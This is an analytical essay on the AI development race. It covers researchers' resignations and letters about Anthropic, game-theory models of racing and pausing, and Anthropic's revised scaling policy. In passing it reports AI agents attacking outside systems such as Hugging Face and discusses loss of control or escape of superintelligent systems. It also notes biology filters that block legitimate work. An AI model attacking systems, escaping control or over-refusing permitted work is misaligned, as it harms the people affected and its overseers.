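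### Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pre-training at the two companies. In a thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees replied in agreement. Days later, Amodei published his call for a slower pace.

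Coxon's account of Anthropic is close to the building claim. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply absorbed what is at stake. People at Anthropic understand it well, he wrote, but they are racing to be first because they expect everyone else to be irresponsible, and conclude that they must do the job themselves, however dangerous it is. Rediff's *Former Anthropic Researcher Alleges AI Firms Are 'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026) reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack, its staff messaging service. He thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without either government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He wanted the major US companies to agree to such a slowdown.

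Coxon saw a difference between the companies, which supports the claim that *a* is lower than *b*. But he also thought that the people who understood the danger best were racing because they understood it. If so, a more worried company won't necessarily put less pressure on the others. Coxon worked at both companies, so he is a good witness to what their staff believe, but he knows no better than anyone else how fast OpenAI would have gone if Anthropic had never existed.

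### Amodei's reply to Calvin

Amodei gave his most detailed defence of Anthropic's record in October 2026. The company had been answering criticism of its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic was still not addressing the central issue, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Calvin listed nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic was acting as its own warnings required. They included its deals for computing power, its weaker safety documents, its plans for a team to design its own chips, its heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. He also cited the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

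Amodei replied two days later by listing nine decisions from the past year that had lost Anthropic money or political support. He agreed that Anthropic could have better handled three things Calvin had raised: the remark about second place, the draft bill and a letter that played down its models' attacks on outside systems. He defended the changes to the safety documents as necessary flexibility. He wrote that the chips, the computing deals and the use of Claude in research were ordinary business and followed from a strategy that depends on being at the frontier.

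Several of the decisions on Amodei's list had serious drawbacks for Anthropic. The filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons also block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them. In June 2026, when few people in the industry wanted such a law, Amodei argued publicly that governments should be able to block the release of a model. The US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over whether it could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) recounts. Although Amodei acknowledges that one could find a selfish motive for each decision, it is hard to find a single one that explains them all.

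The list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, which should lower *a*. It is much weaker evidence that rivals imitate Anthropic, and some of the entries suggest they don't. Amodei writes that, as far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. Competitors sometimes advertise that their models are more permissive instead of copying Anthropic's biological filters. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, but Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI no longer does. In these cases Anthropic set an example that put it at some disadvantage, and its competitors either ignored the example or took the business.

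Amodei told Calvin that the race to the top is hugely more effective at the frontier, but a month later he wrote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If a close second has nearly as much influence as the leader, Anthropic could gain most of the benefit without always releasing the strongest model. If it has much less, as he told Calvin, Anthropic can't gain most of the benefit without putting pressure on everyone else. Neither he nor his critics have shown how quickly influence falls with rank.

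### Zarkesh's letter

Zarkesh left Anthropic in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that its existence made the world better off. Over the next three months he had hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the press, which strengthened his doubts. He publicised his letter on 1 December. His most original argument concerns how believing the building claim affects a company.

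Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's founders sincerely believed that the world would be better off if the people developing advanced AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He also thinks the company selects for altruism and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But anyone who believes that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify compromising on safety to stay at the frontier. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk its position.

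He gives two examples of safety policies that he thinks gave way to competition. One is the promise to pause. The other is Anthropic's decision, since reversed, to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what a business customer sends to its models or gets back. Records make misuse easier to detect, but many businesses don't want an AI company to keep them.

Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. He worries that this gives the company an incentive to keep a pessimistic view of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman, because judging them more charitably would make its own acceleration harder to justify on safety grounds.

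Suppose Anthropic believes that the risk without it is 20%, that its own risk is 10%, and that *k* is 1.2. With an even chance of arriving first, the formula gives a total risk of 18%, so Anthropic expects joining to make the world safer. But if its rivals are more careful than it thinks and the risk without it is really 12%, joining raises the total to 13.2%. Anthropic can therefore be right about its own system and still increase the danger, because it overestimated the risk from its rivals. This gives its staff an incentive to discount evidence that a rival such as OpenAI is careful, since accepting it could mean concluding that their own work was doing harm.

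Zarkesh says that many of his colleagues at Anthropic thought of themselves above all as altruists, which made it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. He found the possibility deeply unsettling himself, and it became harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. The intelligent, well-meaning people around him shared his biases, and he recognised only after he left how far he had been reasoning towards a conclusion he wanted. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he had called the company's culture a "hive mind" while still there, but had not realised that its distrust might be turning important potential partners into enemies.

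He worries more about the damage to cooperation than about the acceleration. He thinks Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" views of its competitors and of China have held back agreements both within the United States and between countries. Any agreement to slow down would suit some companies better than others, and no agreement could rely on a perfect measure of danger. Even with outside evaluators, the companies would have to make judgement calls and trust one another to respect the spirit of the agreement, so there will always be reasonable objections to any proposal. A company convinced that the world needs it to lead may be unable to tell, even privately, whether it objects because the proposal is bad or because it would lose the lead.

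Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision to publish how well its successive base models predict text, a figure that AI companies guard closely. He calls this an olive branch because OpenAI could not be sure anyone would reciprocate, but he recognises that a limit based on that figure might favour OpenAI. He was angry that Amodei mentioned the disclosure only in passing. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes his conclusion about the race to the top, that it is difficult to lead people by example after alienating them. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk more, and says his earlier view of Altman was "far too cynical".

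In his letter, he does not call for Anthropic to close. He gives it a great deal of credit for researching alignment, working on regulation, postponing its next model and moving many capabilities researchers to safety. He thinks it is in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better, and that its existence can now be justified without a low opinion of everyone else.

His argument got an early test three days after he publicised the letter. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's own figures for the same measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. Anthropic therefore reciprocated quickly, but Kaplan also objected that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. These criticisms are reasonable, and Zarkesh had made a similar one himself, but he had also predicted that nobody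 would be able to separate such objections from competitive interest.

Some independent reporting supports his picture of the company. In July 2026 Axios described Anthropic as more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, and as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight. But the fight with the Defense Department was about surveillance and weapons, so part of that isolation comes from positions that many people concerned about safety would want Anthropic to take. Distrust can also slow the race. For example, Anthropic limits how much its Claude Fable 5 model helps with frontier AI development because it fears assisting developers without comparable safeguards.

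Anthropic's incentive to distrust OpenAI doesn't make OpenAI trustworthy. Zarkesh says there are historical reasons for the distrust, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. OpenAI has its own incentive to think badly of Anthropic. His argument does show that Anthropic's opinion of its rivals is weak evidence about them, since the company would be under pressure to hold it whether or not it was true. An estimate of *b* should come from someone whose work doesn't depend on the answer.

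### Measured terms and guesses

Nobody has measured any of the four terms directly. The chance of arriving first, *q*, has the most data behind it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together on public benchmarks, so one in three is a more natural guess for Anthropic than one in two. METR's finding that Anthropic has nearly doubled its pace might justify a higher figure, but no comparable data on the other companies' unreleased models is public.

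The break-even value depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is a matter of opinion because the grades, incident reports and outside reviews that bear on *a* and *b* aren't probabilities. The ratio also changes, because competition can make a careful company less careful, as Zarkesh says it has. An estimate of *a* based on the founders' intentions in 2021 would therefore be too low.

The evidence on *k* is the weakest. METR measured Anthropic's speed, not how much it speeds up everyone else. Even a good estimate of that effect would only be a number of months. Someone would still have to work out how much safety research and regulation would have happened in that time, and how much danger this work would have removed. The effect of Anthropic's example on rivals is no better known, because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic.

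With a one-in-three chance of arriving first, Anthropic leaves total risk unchanged at a *k* of 1.20 if it is half as risky as the alternative, and at 1.03 if it is only 10% less risky. In the second case, one would need to know *k* to within a few percent to say whether Anthropic has lowered or raised total risk.

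## What game theory says about racing a less careful rival

In the formula for total risk, *k* stands for the danger that an extra competitor adds by making everyone hurry. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why developers would hurry. Two developers who both want to go slowly can still end up racing because each expects the other to.

### A race between two developers

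Suppose that Magma has one rival, equally capable and equally careful, and that each chooses once between racing and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both. So *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, compared with how much better winning is. If both pause, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of a safe win later, which is worth 0.5. If either or both race, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A lone racer always beats a developer that pauses, and two racers have equal chances. These are Magma's expected payoffs:

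| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Magma pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| Magma races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival races, the chance of catastrophe is 15% whatever Magma does. The term −0.15*C* is therefore in the payoffs of both of Magma's options and cancels when Magma compares them. Racing is better by 0.425, even if the catastrophe is human extinction.

If the rival pauses, there is danger only if Magma races. Racing is then better for Magma than pausing only if 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, so *C* must be below 2.33.

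When *C* is below 2.33, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, but if both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15*C*, which is less than the 0.5 each would get if both paused. Some people hold values that put *C* in this range. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" amounts to a *C* below zero. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials who reasoned this way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

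When *C* is above 2.33, the game becomes a trust game, also called a stag hunt. Each developer now prefers to match the other's choice, so pausing together and racing together are both stable. The outcome depends on how likely each thinks the other is to pause. If *C* is 3, Magma should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 81% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 52% if *C* is 5 and to 27% if *C* is 10.

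Expecting a rival to race can therefore start a race that neither side wanted. Suppose *C* is 5 and Magma's leaders put the chance that the rival will pause at 40%, when the rival is actually willing to pause. Magma races. The rival sees this and races too, and Magma's leaders take that as proof that they were right. Premise 1, that others will build advanced AI no matter what the careful developer does, is hard to test because rivals who are racing against Magma now might not have raced if Magma had held back.

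This may already be happening between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States created and promoted nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and Rendall and colleagues compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat. They also doubt that the US government consistently acts as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But they worry that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted.

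In the blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher calculates how likely a catastrophe has to be before the race becomes a trust game instead. The teacher gives a joint pause a value of zero and assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, so the teacher concludes that cooperation with China should be possible by their own estimates. That is reasonable if they also think a catastrophe is many times worse than losing. But a trust game only makes a joint pause possible, and each side would still need a reason to expect the other to pause.

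### If a second racer adds danger

The cancellation holds only if the chance of catastrophe is the same with one racer as with two. Two racers could well be more dangerous, since each may take fewer precautions to keep up with the other. The loser may also finish its system. If each system has an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 28%.

Suppose mutual racing raises the risk to 25%, while a lone racer's risk stays at 15%. If the rival races, racing is now worth 0.375 − 0.25*C* to Magma, and pausing is still worth −0.15*C*. Magma adds ten percentage points of risk by joining, so racing is the better choice only if *C* is below 3.75. Above that, Magma does better by pausing, even if it is certain the rival will race.

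This version probably fits present conditions better, because followers soon catch up, so a race is unlikely to end with only one dangerous system. Here, the speed at which followers catch up is a reason not to race, though people often cite it to argue that pausing is futile.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume a fixed danger. In their model, two countries choose between steady and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. If either accelerates, both bear the same cost. Acceleration is the better choice whatever the other country does if

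(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > shared cost,

where *A* is the value of getting AGI first, *B* is the value of getting it second, and *x* is the chance that a steady country still gets there before an accelerating one. For example, if *x* is 0.2 and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, acceleration gains a country 3. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 3 and a trust game if it is above. In both cases a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

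### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can also cut safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7. It loses to a less capable team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.9 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

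Teams also differ in enmity, *e*, the model's term for how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who succeeds. On the scale of the two-developer example, *C* equals (1 − *e*)/*e*, so *C* is 0 when *e* is 1 and 2.33 when *e* is 0.3.

Each team cuts safety until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. With *μ* set to 2, the formulas for three levels of information give these chances of disaster:

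| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The first column gives one way to work out *k*. At full enmity, a fourth team raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 50%, so *k* is 1.5. A fifth raises it from 50% to 60%, so *k* is 1.2. This supports the idea that a new entrant adds less risk in a crowded race, although here the newcomer is no more careful than anyone else.

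Information raises the risk in the table because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to take chances. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a winner with a lead of 0.1 has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, while one with a lead of 1 can be completely safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are nearly tied and can see this from public benchmarks, which is a dangerous combination in this model.

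However, extra teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. When the relative importance of capability (*μ*) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

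In the model, taking precautions always slows a developer down. That isn't true of every precaution, since a company can gain customers by being more reliable. But it is probably true of the precautions that matter most here, such as holding back a finished AI system for several months of tests.

### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in May 2026, makes the cancellation the centre of a model of deployment. Suppose that a system costs 1 to build, has an 85% chance of being aligned, and would cause a catastrophe costing each side 20 if it were not. The first to deploy takes the whole prize. If the prize is 3, the first developer can expect

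0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 20 − 1 = −1.45,

and the second can expect −3, because it suffers the same catastrophe without any chance of the prize. Deploying is a bad bet, but it is better than letting the rival deploy.

If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 20, a developer with no rival would wait until the prize was worth at least 4.71, while a developer with a rival deploys as soon as it is worth more than 1.18. If the loss is 100, the first threshold rises to 18.8 and the second doesn't change. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It grows as the catastrophe gets worse, so developers deploy against their own interests in more situations.

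Both developers in that region would prefer that nobody deployed, since each would then get zero instead of −1.45 or −3. Tan leaves that option out of the comparison because the model covers a race already under way, in which each side treats the other's acceleration as given. The model therefore explains why a developer would race a rival who is certain to deploy, but it doesn't show that two developers who could both still wait would fail to wait.

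### If the rival is less careful

So far the rival has been as careful as Magma. Now suppose Magma's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's a 20% chance. If both race, each wins half the time and the overall risk is 15%. If Magma pauses while the rival races, the risk is 20%. Racing is now better for Magma by 0.45 + 0.05*C*. *C* no longer cancels, but a worse catastrophe gives Magma more reason to race.

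Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It equals the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two developers' chances of building an aligned system. With a catastrophe cost of 20 and a difference of ten percentage points, the premium is 2, which exceeds the cost of building the system in Tan's example. The developer would therefore deploy the system even if the system itself were worth nothing, just to stop the rival from deploying first.

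If the rival agreed that it was the less careful developer, it could have the opposite motive. Joining a race against Magma would raise the risk from 10% to 15%, so the rival should pause once *C* is above 8. But a rival that also thinks it is the safer one will do the same calculation as Magma, and both will race at any value of *C*, even though at least one of them is wrong about being safer. The distrust among the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could sustain a race in this way even if all of them care more about preventing a catastrophe than about winning.

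Even these two developers would prefer to pause together if *C* is above 4. But to pause, each needs much more confidence that the other will too. When *C* is 10, each has to think the other is at least 61% likely to pause, compared with 27% when both know they are equally careful. Magma gives up more by pausing against a racer if it thinks the racer is reckless.

### Liability and sharing the prize

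Developers in Tan's model would race less if the winner lost more or gained less by deploying. The first remedy is a large deposit that a developer pays before deployment and loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the developer that deploys can lose the deposit, so this loss doesn't cancel out. To make developers as cautious as society would want, the deposit must be twice the harm the catastrophe does to each side, or 40 in the example.

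No company could deposit twice the cost of human extinction, as Tan recognises, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments. Tan's figure may also be too high. In the formula, a developer loses the deposit only if its system proves to be misaligned, but in the description, it loses the deposit after any uncertified deployment. Under that second rule, a deposit of 6 would be enough in the example.

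The second remedy gives the loser part of the prize. If both sides got half, neither would gain by deploying first. In the example, giving the loser 43% would make developers wait as long as society would want. Karnofsky's suggestion that a rival might own shares in Magma works the same way. Courts could enforce such an arrangement between companies, but it is less credible between states, because a winner that dominated every other country could refuse to share.

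Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes people take the danger seriously, won't slow the race by itself. It could even lead developers who think they are safer than their rivals to speed up. Events in 2026 count somewhat against this. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei called for a slower pace, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic later postponed its next model. These steps were small and the race continued, but they fit a trust game, in which greater fear of catastrophe makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

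### A leader that pauses while the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and ask when each would benefit from a moratorium on superintelligence. This depends on four variables: the gap in capability, how much better it is to win than to lose safely, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about the technology, which makes the winner harder to predict. In their model, a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure from surveys of experts. A state that pauses is slower but completely safe, and it can still win.

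They find four possible outcomes: both states race, both pause, the two are in a trust game, or the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, which they call "Subversion". The ranges of *C* below come from their formulas for a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty. In the right-hand column, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| Outcome | Equal capability | Frontrunner well ahead |
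|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust game | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

When the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, the frontrunner's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%. But the chance of catastrophe also falls, from 15% to about 6%, because the dangerous system now arrives first only if the laggard wins. If *C* is 2, the frontrunner is better off pausing. The laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A careful leader can therefore do better by slowing down, even if it knows a less careful follower won't.

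Greater uncertainty about the technology makes pausing more attractive, because a state that cuts corners is less sure to gain anything by it. Equally capable states both pause when *C* is above 8.9, and doubling the uncertainty lowers that threshold to 2.2. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes pausing easier.

Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing warnings from researchers, opinion polls and the government safety institutes set up since 2023. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that leaders now fear a catastrophe more than losing the race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" from September 2026.

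### Why the two models disagree

In Tan's model, making the catastrophe worse never deters a racer, while in Roussel and colleagues' model, a severe enough catastrophe deters everyone. The results differ because the models have different assumptions about what happens when one side holds back.

In Tan's basic model, a developer that waits leaves deployment to a rival whose system is equally dangerous. Waiting doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, its system is safe. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe, and this reduction matters more the worse the catastrophe would be. Between equally capable states, pausing against a racer lowers the risk only from 15% to about 12%, so *C* has to reach 8.9 before pausing is worthwhile. If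 a pausing state had no chance of winning, pausing wouldn't lower the risk, and the model would give Tan's result.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what "pause" means. A company that closes its training programme can't win, so Tan's model fits it better, unless its withdrawal makes its rivals slower or more careful. A company that keeps building but takes every precaution is closer to Roussel and colleagues' pausing state. Their results support building carefully, even if that is slower, but they don't show that a company should stop altogether. They also depend on precautions working. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a careful winner is no safer than a careless one, the risk of catastrophe is the same whoever wins, so it again cancels out of the comparison.

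Premise 1 has a similar ambiguity. "Others will build it anyway" could just mean that other systems will exist, but the cancellation works only if it means that the danger will be the same whatever the careful developer does. That contradicts premise 3, which says that a careful developer at the frontier reduces the danger. Once Magma claims that its choices affect the total risk, it has to ask whether slowing down would reduce that risk more than racing would.

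### What winning is worth

The models above mostly treat losing as a disaster in itself. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the benefits of winning may be smaller, and the dangers of racing much larger, than supporters of a race think. Supporters see the main benefit as preventing an adversary from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that nobody could resist it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country could also prevent this through cooperation, and perhaps through carefully designed deterrence.

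A winner's advantage might not last. Spies could steal the technology, and a country with nuclear weapons could take countermeasures to protect its arsenal. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether such countermeasures would work. Some fear that superintelligence could find hidden submarines and missile launchers or build a perfect missile defence.

Suppose that in the two-developer example, the loser of a safe race keeps 40% of what the winner gets. Racing against a rival that pauses is then worthwhile only if *C* is below 1, compared with 2.33 when the loser gets nothing. If the loser keeps 70%, racing against a pausing rival is never worthwhile. Followers are only months behind on public benchmarks, so losing might not be much worse than winning. But if automated research lengthens the winner's lead, the race would be closer to winner-takes-all.

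In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, an assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question. They also assume that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that under these assumptions, racing is self-defeating.

Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it arrived too suddenly for other states to keep up and could defeat nuclear deterrence. Rivals who understood this would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. People are also most likely to lose control during a sudden jump in capability, and a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its own country if it escaped. If people did keep control, whoever ran the system could gain enough power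 to end democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which they prefer mutual restraint and race only if they think others will.

In the example, if a lone racer also faces a 10% chance of a war as bad as an AI catastrophe, racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.765 − 0.235*C*. Racing is then the better choice only if *C* is below 1.13. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would be reluctant to strike a nuclear-armed country over something that looked harmless. An attack would be more likely if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast.

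Katzke and Futerman's argument is effective against someone who wants to race because they think superintelligence would be a decisive weapon. It is weaker against someone who expects a slower contest for markets and influence, in which a rival has little reason to start a war. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), which analyzes another series of race games, suggests that accumulating risks could create conditions for cooperation.

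### From states to companies

Most of these models describe two states, but Magma is a company with several competitors. In the two-developer example, each has an even chance of the prize if both pause. With five developers, each has only a 20% chance, so even if the other four pause, a developer prefers to pause only when *C* exceeds 4.33. It is also harder to trust that all rivals will pause. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of pausing, all four pause only 41% of the time. Roussel and colleagues, too, expect extra players to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

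A state can also slow all of its companies at once, which a single company can't do. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country guides its companies' choices, so when the United States goes slowly in their model, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do. If only Anthropic went slowly, the other two could still race. A result that favours a pause by the United States is therefore a reason for a law, but it doesn't show that one American company should pause alone.

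Models in which each company chooses only once leave out the money companies earn before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues include it in a second model, in which countries choose repeatedly and AGI might arrive in any round. If steady development earns more in the meantime, cooperation can last while AGI seems distant. For AI companies, rushing seems more likely to earn more, because the first to release a better model wins customers. Suppose that rushing earns a company an extra 0.1 in each year without AGI, but leaves it 0.3 worse off in the year AGI arrives because of the danger. The company then does better by rushing until the chance of AGI arriving that year exceeds 25%. Even a company that fears the outcome could therefore race until the danger was close, much like one that plans to stop just before the danger and give up its lead.

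The people making decisions may not want what is best for their company or country either. A commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* observes that fast progress could decide whether a leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. Staff may care about their shares, their reputation or their conscience. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their treatment of states, since a governing party also has to win elections.

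In other respects companies have an easier problem than states. American developers share a government that could require safety certificates and deposits, while no authority could impose them on both the United States and China. Companies can buy shares in one another. They can also copy one another's safety methods, which none of these models takes into account. And they can slow down without stopping. Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle option, continuing development with more attention to safety, might be the best choice in some circumstances.

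In most of the models, both sides also choose at the same time, but a real company can slow down first and let its rivals see that it has. In a trust game, this gives a rival a better reason to expect restraint than a statement of good intentions would, though it also gives the rival a chance to get ahead.

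## Safety promises that depend on what competitors do

A developer can give its rivals a reason to expect restraint by promising it in advance. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, except in extreme emergencies. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and its remaining promises to delay apply only when its competitors are far behind or have strong safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also put conditions about competitors into their safety policies. Through these conditions, the argument that less careful developers will build advanced AI anyway now affects which safeguards a company needs before it goes ahead with a dangerous model.

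### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally set out AI Safety Levels, each of which matched a degree of dangerous capability with the safeguards Anthropic would need before going further. Its central promise, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could build models faster than it could meet the matching safety requirements.

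Anthropic widened the exception over time. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Many readers still thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

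Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed this language. The stated reason is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all made some sacrifice but nobody gains much by making it alone. Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The July 2026 version keeps this remark.

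The old policy already had an exception for that situation, so Anthropic could have kept its promise until a reckless rival appeared. Williams and Freund think that would have been worse. To use the exception, Anthropic would have had to argue that its model added little risk, and it would have had an incentive to argue this even when it was false. The old thresholds also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached one, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

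It was becoming hard to judge whether a model had crossed the thresholds. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It conceded that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Version 3.0 also reversed the burden of proof. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if it believed that a careless rival had reached a threshold or was close to it. Now it has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that every close rival is careful. Anthropic therefore no longer has to pause when it cannot tell how close or how careful its rivals are.

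Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. But it now lists protection against theft of model weights by the most capable states as a recommendation for the whole industry. It replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it says are not hard commitments, and with Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months.

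### Three cases in Appendix A

Anthropic lists its promises about competitors in Appendix A of the policy. These are the terms in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July:

| Case | Trigger | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
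| Competitors with strong safety | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed to do so |
| One better measure | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

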